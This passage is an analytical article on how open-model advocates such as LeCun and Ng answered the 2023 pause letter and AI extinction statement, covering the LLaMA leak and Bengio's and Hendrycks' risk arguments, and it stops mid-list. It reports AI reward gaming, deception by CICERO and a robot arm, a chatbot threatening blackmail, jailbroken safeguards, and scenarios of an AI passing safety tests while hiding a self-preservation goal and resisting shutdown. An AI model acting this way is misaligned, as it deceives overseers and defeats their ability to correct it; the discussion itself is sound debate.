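# Open-model advocates' responses to the 2023 pause letter and the AI extinction statement

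## The two 2023 documents and the open-model camp

In the spring of 2023, two non-profit organisations published warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter) asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), a single sentence about the danger that AI could drive humanity extinct. Tens of thousands of people signed one or both.

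Some of the loudest objections came from open-model advocates, the people and organisations who publicly argue that developers should release AI models for anyone to download, run and alter. Many of them called the warnings hype or fantasy, and some accused the signatories of hidden motives. Whether these replies succeed depends on what each document claims, and the two make rather different claims.

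### The pause letter

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the press first reported it on 29 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most powerful language model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign.

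The pause letter opens with the premise that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence carry profound risks. A footnote cites twelve works in support, as different as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper on the social and environmental costs of large language models. Another footnote supports the statement that current systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" by citing two papers on GPT-4, one by OpenAI and one by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The letter's evidence for GPT-4's capabilities therefore came from the firms that sold it, which is relevant to the charge of hype.

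The institute then asks whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. Losing control here means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The institute answers that nobody should develop a powerful system until there is well-founded confidence that its effects will be good and its risks manageable, and that this confidence must be stronger when the possible effects are bigger.

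The pause letter therefore called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is a very high standard. Its footnote cites principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as legal precedent, but those set a considerably looser one, that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". The institute added that it did not want to pause AI development in general, and it cited human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos as technologies on which society had already held back.

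Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter does not define a model's "power". Two days later the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, with the pause applying above some threshold. It also stressed that the pause would affect only "a very small pool of actors".

The early signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. How many people signed in all is harder to say than one would expect:

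| Date (2023) | Source | Signatures on the pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Kahn | over 1,100 |
| 31 March | Institute's newsletter | over 30,000 |
| 12 April | Institute's policy brief | over 20,000 |
| Spring | MIT student study | over 50,000 |
| 21 September | Institute's six-month review | more than 30,000 |

The newsletter figure comes from Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, and the lower one, published twelve days later, from the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The outlier comes from Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023), which surveyed early signatories. By September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) again gave 30,000, and a later copy of the letter's page shows 31,810. "Over 30,000" is the safer figure. The 50,000 may be a count of submissions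 before the institute removed some, but that is a guess.

The institute admitted that the letter had reached social media before its planned release and that pranksters had added false names. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* that the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on the list of signatories and then disappeared. The same happened with the name of Yann LeCun, who had not signed and became one of the letter's best-known opponents.

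### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement on 30 May 2023. The 22-word text said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by that day, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. This time the organisers checked each name by email or personal contact, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

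Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks or the remedies, and that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". A preamble explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should show them how many others shared that concern. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023) noted that this preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

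### Six claims

Between them the documents make six claims. Five come from the pause letter and the last from the extinction statement.

1. AI is becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.
2. Labs are racing to build systems that nobody, their makers included, can understand, predict or reliably control.
3. Developers should build powerful systems only once they can expect the effects to be good and the risks to be manageable.
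4. Training beyond GPT-4 should therefore stop for at least six months, by government moratorium if necessary.
5. New oversight is needed, such as audits, the tracking of computing power and liability for harm.
6. The risk of extinction from AI deserves global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Claims 1 and 2 are factual, so evidence can count for or against them. As evidence of the race in claim 2, Struckman and Kupiec cite Microsoft's chief executive, who said "a race starts today" when launching an AI-powered search engine. Claims 3 to 5 are proposals, which a critic can reject while accepting every fact in the letter. Claim 6 is also a proposal, but it includes the factual claim that the risk of extinction is large enough to be worth a global effort.

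Accepting claim 6 also does not commit anyone to claim 4. Altman signed the extinction statement while OpenAI kept building larger models, and he favoured licensing, which would require developers to get official permission to train or release powerful models. On the day the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

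The documents also give readers different grounds for belief. The pause letter gives reasons, some of them thin, with footnotes that readers can follow and judge, while the extinction statement gives none. The statement's press release adds a comparison with the atomic scientists of the 1940s, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, and a plea from Hendrycks for early safeguards, but it doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction. It also lists the signatories' credentials: they include people who wrote the standard textbooks, the two most cited computer scientists, and the people behind every version of GPT. The statement is expert testimony, so its force depends on whether the experts know the subject and mean what they say.

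Showing that a signatory stands to profit from fear of AI therefore does little against claim 1 or 2, since GPT-4's abilities don't depend on who describes them. It carries some weight against claim 6 as CAIS presented it, because the signatories' credibility was the only support offered. Even then, it would not show that the risk is small. Arguments for taking extinction seriously were already in print, several of them in the pause letter's footnotes, and a critic who discredited every signatory would still have to answer them. The contrast between the two documents is also one of degree, since Struckman and Kupiec credit expert signatures with much of the pause letter's fame as well.

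### Open weights and the LLaMA leak

A language model consists largely of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send questions over the internet, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. It can then watch for misuse, change the model or cut a customer off. A company can instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can study the model, adapt it to their own language or trade, and run it without sending private data to anyone. They can also remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

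In early 2023 open-weight models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX lagged well behind the best closed ones. Meta changed that, partly by accident, with LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that it announced on 24 February. For a given training budget, the usual advice favoured a larger model trained on less text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, instead trained smaller models for longer, on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) from public sources, because smaller models cost less to run. The version with 13 billion parameters ran on a single graphics processor and beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. The largest version was competitive with the best models that Google and DeepMind had described, although it trailed them by a few points on a broad test of academic knowledge.

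Meta at first offered LLaMA under a non-commercial licence and promised to grant access case by case, mainly to researchers (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it was the first time a major technology firm's restricted language model had leaked to the public. Meta sent takedown requests but stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. CyberScoop explained that users who had the weights could tune the model for any purpose.

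The leak set off an argument over open and closed AI research, which Fortune (2023) was covering by 8 March, three weeks before the pause letter became public. Critics of openness said it would hand tools to bad actors. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, conceded that spam, scams and propaganda were real risks but judged that earlier open models had done far more good than harm "so far". It added that restricting the release would hold back conscientious researchers, who would respect Meta's terms, while bad actors used the leaked weights freely. A Stanford team that had built a LLaMA variant called Alpaca was already withholding its weights while it talked to Meta.

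### Why the pause and the oversight worried people who release models

Read literally, claim 4 would not have stopped any open model of the time. The Future of Life Institute estimated that training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token) gives about 5.5 × 10²³ for the largest LLaMA, around a fortieth as much. A six-month pause at the frontier would also have given open developers time to catch up.

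Open-model advocates worried that a state with the power to enforce a moratorium on training runs above one threshold could later choose a lower one. Ng, whose reply Kahn quoted on the first day, argued that only governments could enforce the pause and that government enforcement would be "anti-competitive" and "a terrible precedent". A lasting limit at GPT-4's level would also have left the strongest existing model under the control of one company, which had published neither the model's weights nor the details of how it was built.

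Claim 5 was the more direct threat, though one has to look past the letter to see it. The letter mentions audits, certification, liability and ways "to track model leaks" in a single sentence, and it contains no word about open release. The institute's policy brief, three weeks after the letter's date, is far more specific. The Future of Life Institute recommended that:

- accredited outside auditors certify high-risk systems, including general-purpose models trained with large amounts of computation, before anyone deploys them;
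- governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment;
- developers of general-purpose systems be strictly liable for resulting harm, meaning liable even without negligence;
- governments require watermarks in AI models, so that developers can trace and pursue whoever leaks them.

A company that sells access to its model can comply with most of these proposals because it knows its customers and can fix faults that auditors find. A university group or volunteers who post weights online can do neither, and they have no revenue to pay for certification or damages. The brief also proposed joint liability for developer and user where the developer had "explicitly or implicitly authorized" the deployment, and a free public download looks a lot like authorisation. The watermarking proposal would not have outlawed deliberate release, but the brief used LLaMA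 as its example of the problem, describing as a "lab leak" what many open-model advocates regarded as a windfall for research. By September the Future of Life Institute was calling for licences, to be granted only to developers who had proved their systems safe. The fear that oversight would squeeze out open models was therefore a reasonable reading of where the institute was heading, but less so of the letter people had signed in March.

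### The respondents

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led Meta's AI research when the documents appeared. Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), ran the start-up Landing AI and taught the subject to a very large online audience. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which offers free courses and software so that people outside the big companies can train models. LAION, a German non-profit run largely by volunteers, publishes huge collections of captioned images for training and answered the pause letter with its own petition. The company Hugging Face hosts open models and data on its website. Several of its staff, including the ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, replied as individuals. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, sat on Meta's board.

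Open-model advocates had different interests and views. Andreessen and LeCun had ties to a company that gained from open release, while LAION's volunteers mostly did not. Mitchell, who had co-written the paper on the risks of language models that the pause letter cites first, wanted more attention to AI's harms, whereas Andreessen wanted much less alarm about AI. Advocates also disagreed about the leak of LLaMA's weights. Ng's company was arguing for wide availability, but Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was warning users not to upload the weights, according to Vice. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had helped create the openly released image generator Stable Diffusion, signed both documents.

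## What the signatories argued, and the open-model figures who signed

The extinction statement gives no reasons and the pause letter gives few. Most of the signatories' best case is in four other texts published from March to June 2023: the Future of Life Institute's FAQ, two long posts by Bengio, and a paper by Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, which they revised that October. Together, these texts describe two routes to catastrophe. In one, nobody intends any harm, but people lose control of a system that pursues the wrong goal. In the other, a system does exactly what a malicious person tells it to do.

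### From a wrong goal to loss of control

The first route needs AI far more capable than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute wrote that no natural law rules out artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, and that many commercial labs were openly aiming for it. It added that it might be wrong about this. In May, Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, gave a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

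1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible.
2. A computer that learned as well as a human would generally overtake humans, because it could copy itself onto other computers, pool what all the copies learn, and read far more than any person can.
3. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Someone who combined this with superhuman ability would have an autonomous superintelligent agent.
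4. Unless the agent's goals strictly include human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm whenever people compete with it for resources or stand in its way.
5. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such goals, so a dangerous agent becomes possible as soon as someone works out how to build superintelligence.

Bengio concluded only that somebody could build a dangerous system, and he granted that it might not cause harm even if built.

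Step 4 needs the most defence, since a superintelligent system would presumably understand what people meant. Bengio replied in his June *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that a system can understand what people want without doing it. Developers can only reward what they can measure, which is a stand-in for what they want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls the resulting failure "proxy gaming". Its clearest example is an AI that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. Players could score by hitting targets along the course, and the AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets again and again. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more than it would have by following the course. Bengio saw a similar problem in chatbots, because training them on human ratings rewards answers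 that please and convince the raters, whether or not the answers are true.

A capable agent with a wrong goal might acquire power and resist correction, because more resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Bengio imagined a military AI that is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks, works out that it needs more data, and treats the enemy population as an obstacle. He also thought that small errors in a goal would matter more as the agent's power grew, and he compared such agents to companies. Society wants useful goods from companies but tells them to maximise profit within the law, and bigger companies are better at finding loopholes or lobbying for new ones.

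Bengio argued that people might not be able to switch off a dangerous system, because software is easy to copy, the system might gain power too fast or too imperceptibly for anyone to react, and people who had come to depend on it might resist. Hendrycks and colleagues added that a system might behave well only while being tested, much as Volkswagen's engines ran clean only in the laboratory. In one of their stories, a company keeps training its AI until it passes every safety test, but the training fails to remove a goal of self-preservation that the AI has acquired. The AI is helpful while people could easily shut it down, and by the time its behaviour changes, so many people rely on it that a shutdown would be ruinous. In another version, people gradually hand over control for years before anything goes wrong.

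The evidence for proxy gaming was good in 2023, since several real systems had done it. There was also some evidence of deception: a robot arm had learned to place its hand between a camera and a ball so that it only seemed to have grasped the ball, and Meta's own CICERO, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, had misled its allies. For the last and most important step, in which an AI seeks power over people, Hendrycks and colleagues had little more than analogies and a hide-and-seek game in which the hiders learned to build shelters. They acknowledged that their premises about power-seeking were "plausible but not certain".

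### Why the burden of proof should fall on developers

This reasoning supports claim 2, that labs are racing to build systems they cannot understand or reliably control. Developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, and they only partly understand the result. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened to blackmail a philosophy professor a few months earlier. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It also denied that anyone "wins" by being the first to build something uncontrollable.

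Claim 3, that developers should have good grounds for confidence before they build powerful systems, follows if some failures are irreversible. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but they couldn't learn from one that ended in a permanent loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted companies to make a positive case for safety before training began, and to show what abilities they expected and how they would monitor the system. Bengio worried most about a sudden jump, in which an algorithmic improvement combined with the huge computing resources already available would leave its discoverers holding "something like dynamite".

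None of this shows that six months was the right length for a pause or that GPT-4 was the right place to stop. Bengio said at the letter's press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In May he proposed a narrower ban, on systems beyond GPT-4 that have autonomy and can act in the world. A lab could have trained a larger model under that rule as long as it did not turn the model into an agent. The rule would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, because users had already turned chatbots into agents with a program called Auto-GPT.

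### Deliberate misuse

In the second route, someone works out how to build a sufficiently powerful AI, the means of running it become widely accessible, and one person who wants to kill a great many people tells it to do so. Bengio thought this the simplest scenario to understand and the fastest way to a rogue AI. It does not depend on any of the disputed claims about what goals an AI might acquire. An AI that follows plain-language instructions would require much less of its user than a nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city. Bengio noted that people had found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within months.

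Hendrycks and colleagues used engineered pandemics as their example of a concrete weapon. They cited an estimate that 30,000 people already had the training and access to create new pathogens, and noted that the cost of gene synthesis was halving about every 15 months. They treated the chance of a catastrophic attack as proportional to the number of people able to carry one out, so an AI assistant that gave many more people the skill would multiply the risk. A pathogen can also spread around the world before anyone mounts a defence.

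Both they and the Future of Life Institute cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI drug-design system that avoided toxic molecules and altered it to seek them out. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The result is striking but supports only part of the argument, because the system was a specialised chemistry tool rather than a chatbot, somebody would still have had to make the molecules it listed, and chemical agents do not spread from person to person. The other example was ChaosGPT, a version of GPT-4 that somebody had set up as an agent and told to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. Bengio called it a joke for now, but asked what would happen in five or ten years.

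Misuse is a more direct concern for open models than loss of control, because one reckless release is enough to make misuse possible. If many research groups can build a dangerous model, the least cautious group decides for everyone whether it is released. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated this with a story about a start-up that shares a biology model with approved researchers. Within weeks the whole model is on the internet, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus. LLaMA had leaked in much the same way a few months earlier.

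### How large is the risk?

Both routes show that a catastrophe is possible. Claim 6 needs more than that, since it ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio offered a way to estimate the size of the risk, based on four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will intentionally tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
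- C: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

All four assume no relevant change in regulation or society. If P<sub>A</sub> to P<sub>D</sub> are their probabilities, the risk is approximately

P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

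The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent. Bengio asked readers to supply their own numbers. Someone who gives each statement a 50 percent chance gets a risk of about 19 percent. Someone who gives A 5 percent, B and C 20 percent each and D 90 percent gets about 0.2 percent, roughly a hundred times less. The formula covers more than extinction, because Bengio also counted severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic.

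He added that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. For example, if a million people can use a dangerous system and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving it a catastrophic order, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. With a thousand users, it is about 0.1 percent. This is perhaps the best quantitative argument against releasing the weights of a dangerous model, but it holds the defences in D fixed. Wide access also gives the system to people who would use it for protection, and how much that raises P<sub>D</sub> is one of the main disagreements between open-model advocates and the signatories.

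Bengio had changed his mind on statement A. He had once expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 95 percent confidence. In July, he told US senators that Hinton and LeCun had also revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level competence (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). He also argued that uncertainty about a scenario's details does not make it unlikely, and that a modest chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so large. This reasoning is sound, but it requires a probability that is not vanishingly small, and Bengio supported that premise by appealing to the many experts who accepted it. The case for claim 6 therefore rested on much more than the extinction statement's list of signatories, though on this point it still relied on expert judgement.

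### What they thought about releasing weights

The institute's FAQ does not mention the release of weights. Bengio discussed it at some length and with apparent regret about his conclusion. He wanted researchers to go on sharing results and code wherever this did not endanger the public, and he thought specialised systems much safer than general ones. He would limit access only to superhuman systems that are "not demonstrably safe". For large general-purpose systems that someone could turn into weapons, he thought governments should consider keeping the weights and some of the engineering tricks out of public hands. Ideally, neutral international organisations would hold them, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the physics laboratory CERN. He quoted Hinton's question, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" He also accepted that these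 restrictions would slow useful research, including research on defences.

Hendrycks and colleagues held much the same view. They wanted the law to require developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before releasing it openly, and they advised labs not to open-source their most powerful systems. Labs should instead offer structured access, in which customers use the model through a cloud service after the provider checks who they are. They also said developers should not use this as an excuse to hide harmless information, such as what they trained a model on.

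They also took seriously the fear that motivates many open-model advocates. They wrote that if only a few governments or companies control powerful AI, the result could be an entrenched totalitarian regime or corporations that drown out citizens' voices. Bengio likewise rejected a global surveillance state, which he expected to put its own survival ahead of safety. These signatories thought public oversight was a better answer to the concentration of power than publishing the weights.

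Bengio wrote that nobody had worked out how to align powerful AI sufficiently with human values. If so, no developer could have shown a superhuman system to be safe, and a limit on systems "not demonstrably safe" would have ruled out open release of such systems until the science improved. The limit would have affected the models of 2023 much less. Bengio thought ChatGPT was not yet dangerous in this sense because it was not smarter than people, and the same reasoning would cover LLaMA. But he did expect hackers to use open models for frauds and disinformation bots.

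### Why Hassabis signed

Hassabis refused to sign the pause letter, which he thought would not help, but two months later he became one of the most prominent signatories of the extinction statement. *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis, gives his reasons in a passage that williamkiely posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *williamkiely's shortform*. Hassabis recalled that he had thought "long and hard" about signing and would have liked an extra sentence on AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all, and he named LeCun, an open-model advocate, as someone who had been spreading that idea.

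Hassabis agreed with LeCun that a safe way to build AI probably exists. But he said that nobody yet knew what it was, and that even if LeCun found it, nothing would stop others from building AI the wrong way. He objected to open models for the same reason. Bad actors could obtain and repurpose them, and he thought advocates of openness had no answer to that.

Hassabis gave this account to his biographer years later, as a company's chief executive, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the aim stated in the statement's 2023 preamble. It also shows how little he thought he was asserting. He said that nobody knew the probability or the timescale, only that the risk was "nonzero". A nonzero risk is enough to rebut someone who says there is no risk, but it doesn't establish claim 6, because many dangers have a nonzero probability and do not rank with nuclear war. But he also said that he suspected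 the risk was significant, and that he expected things to go well if people had time to do the work properly.

Emad Mostaque of Stability AI is on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. Mallaby remarks that only Meta and "the open-weight partisans" were missing from the list, which is true of the loudest critics but not of all open-model advocates.

### The open-model figures on the lists

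Mostaque is the clearest case. Semafor reported that he did not agree with everything in the pause letter but thought the race was moving at an unsafe speed, given that the technology's own creators considered it a possible existential risk. In WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), he called on companies to put commercial priorities aside and pause "for the good of everyone". He argued that if the leading labs believed, as they said, that their systems might threaten humanity, and had no full plan to prevent it, they should stop and assess.

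The pause would have spared every open model of the time, so signing the letter was compatible with supporting open release. Mostaque's later career also suggests that he saw closed labs as a large part of the problem. When he left Stability AI in 2024, he said he wanted to fix the concentration of power in AI. Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor, suggested in NYU Tandon's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’* that Mostaque might be worried about the closed nature of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mostaque's comments on the pause letter do not address the harder question of what he would do with an open model that posed a risk of extinction.

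Connor Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, the volunteer group that built GPT-NeoX. By the time he signed the pause letter, he was running the AI lab Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). His signature, like Mostaque's, was consistent with releasing models as strong as GPT-NeoX, but it does not show that he would have released a much stronger one.

The list of signatories to the extinction statement now describes Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu as co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published the weights of its model Grok-1 in 2024. That release is weaker evidence of what they thought about openness in the spring of 2023, because it came later and a company may release one model for commercial reasons without holding any general view on openness.

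Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, had long argued that security systems become stronger when outsiders can inspect them, which is also a common argument for open models. He signed the extinction statement but qualified his support on his blog within days. He wrote that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction", and that he did not think AI would wipe out humanity. He read the statement as placing AI among the serious risks that governments should manage, a view compatible with open release.

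The pause letter had similar supporters. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told WIRED that he had signed it although existential dangers did not personally concern him. He wanted people to gain some experience with GPT-4 before companies raced to build its successor. A signatory's lack of concern about extinction matters little for the pause letter, because people can support a pause for many reasons, but it matters more for the extinction statement. Schneier's signature is expert support for taking AI seriously, but not for the claim that it might end the human species.

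## LeCun and Ng on why the danger was remote

LeCun first responded to the pause letter in a tweet, which he later deleted. Yao (2023), in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*, quoted him as writing that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. LeCun explained his position in early April 2023, in an online conversation with Ng titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea".

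Both men accepted that AI would become very powerful. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will equal or surpass human intelligence in every domain within the next few decades. Ng thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023). He considered an AI escaping human control implausible for decades, and possibly for centuries. They therefore thought the danger was far off and would be unlikely even when the time came.

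### Fluency and planning

LeCun argued that people are so attuned to language that they mistake fluency for intelligence. He said GPT-4 had learned almost entirely from text, so it had only a superficial grasp of reality and could produce convincing nonsense. A language model trains on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, he said, yet nobody had built a car that could drive itself everywhere. Machines could play chess and write essays, but no robot could clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as any ten-year-old can.

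These comparisons show that language models learn far less efficiently than people and that their abilities are uneven. They are weaker evidence about what a trained model can do, which is the subject of claim 1 of the pause letter. A system that needs 22,000 years' worth of reading to learn programming can still program. A system can also be dangerous without a rounded understanding of the world, which the drug-design AI that proposed chemical weapons lacked.

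LeCun said that language models could repeat plans stored in memory but could not really plan, and that making them bigger would not by itself fix this. GPT-4 and similar models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from those before it. LeCun expected human-level AI to need a different design. If he was right, a wrong goal could not yet lead to loss of control, because the AI would be unable to devise a strategy for gaining power.

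That would have been a good reason not to fear GPT-5, but it was a weaker reason for calm about the longer term, because LeCun expected researchers to supply the missing abilities. Bengio's argument also assumed that somebody would do so, within 5 to 20 years by his estimate. The two old friends disagreed about when this would happen, though their ranges probably overlapped. The planning argument also does little to address deliberate misuse, since a malicious user can do the planning.

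### Seatbelts before cars

LeCun argued that human-level AI was still distant, and that it was premature to discuss how to make such a system safe until researchers had a blueprint for it. He said nobody could have designed seatbelts before there were cars, or safe jet engines before there were aeroplanes. Ng added that if AGI was 50 years away, it was hard to see how a six-month pause would help with the remaining 49 and a half years.

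Ng's example of the progress from GPT-3 to ChatGPT gives some support to the argument that developers make AI safer by working on real models. They trained models to follow instructions and made them noticeably less toxic, and much of what they learned would have been difficult to work out in advance. But the pause would have left GPT-4 and earlier models available for study. Ng said that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than a pause, although under the letter's proposal labs would have spent the six months on safety protocols. His enthusiasm for safety research also fits awkwardly with LeCun's view that the discussion was premature.

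LeCun pointed out that the first cars had poor brakes and no seatbelts, that the roads had no traffic signals, and that people made cars and roads safer as they learned what went wrong. He wanted AI to develop in the same way. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he said that if a small trial caused real harm, the developer should stop that product, though not all research. The larger problem with the comparison is that this method works when early failures are small and leave people able to correct them, and the signatories argued that a loss of control might not be small or correctable. Since no car crash ever threatened everyone, LeCun's examples cannot settle whether they were right.

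### Obscurantism and the printing press

LeCun also objected to the pause on principle, calling it "a new wave of obscurantism" (the practice of deliberately keeping knowledge from people). He favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but thought regulating research would only reduce the knowledge needed to make AI better and safer.

LeCun compared AI to the printing press. The Catholic Church feared that printing would destroy society, he said, and in a sense it did: people read the Bible for themselves, Protestantism followed, and Europe had religious wars for about two centuries. But printing also spread science, rationalism and democracy. The Ottoman Empire stopped the press to protect religious orthodoxy and political power and, in his telling, became an intellectual backwater. LeCun argued that AI would amplify human intelligence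 as printing had, and might bring a new renaissance.

This argument has some force against a ban on AI, but the pause letter did not call for one. LeCun also treated two centuries of war as an acceptable side effect of printing because later generations enjoyed the Enlightenment. Someone worried about extinction can accept that reasoning about printing and still reject it for AI, because extinction would leave no later generations to benefit.

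LeCun's distinction between products and research weakened his argument more than he seemed to notice. He said in the same conversation that OpenAI no longer did research and had become a secretive company developing products, mostly for Microsoft, from ideas published by Google, Meta and university groups. If so, a pause on GPT-4's successors was mainly a pause on products, which he agreed governments could regulate when they endangered the public. He could still argue that governments should intervene when a company releases a model, not when it trains one, which is reasonable as long as a model can't do serious harm before its release.

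LeCun attributed Bengio's signature partly to politics, saying he distrusted companies that control technology for profit and disliked secret research. Bengio did worry about concentrated power, but in his posts over the next two months he argued mainly from the pace of progress and the unsolved problem of control. LeCun's explanation of Bengio's motives did not address those reasons.

### Shutting down the servers

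Ng thought biologists were right to set containment rules for recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms, when they met at Asilomar, California, in 1975. He reasoned that a pathogen might escape and that even the most powerful government cannot switch one off. But he saw no realistic risk that AI would escape, because it would have to outwit billions of people who did not want it to hurt them, and governments could pass laws forcing companies to shut down their servers.

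This works fairly well for a closed model such as GPT-4 but badly for open-weight models, since no law could have recalled every copy of the leaked LLaMA. Yet in the same conversation, Ng called Meta's release of LLaMA "a great thing", and LeCun predicted that people would soon run useful models on their phones. A downloaded model does not spread by itself as a virus does, but a government cannot switch it off once enough people have it.

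An open-model advocate can reply that existing open models are too weak to need switching off. That was true in 2023, and Bengio more or less agreed. But it means those models were safe because they were weak, and the argument about servers doesn't show that the much stronger open models LeCun and Ng hoped to see would be safe.

### Do machines want to dominate?

The last argument from the talk would apply however capable AI became. LeCun thought it very improbable that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent systems and "not smart enough to design good objectives" for them. He also repeated a claim that he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an essay for Scientific American in September 2019. They argued as follows:

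1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which gave them an instinct to survive. Among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so people tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection. They have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give them.
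4. A highly intelligent AI would therefore have no reason to take over the world.

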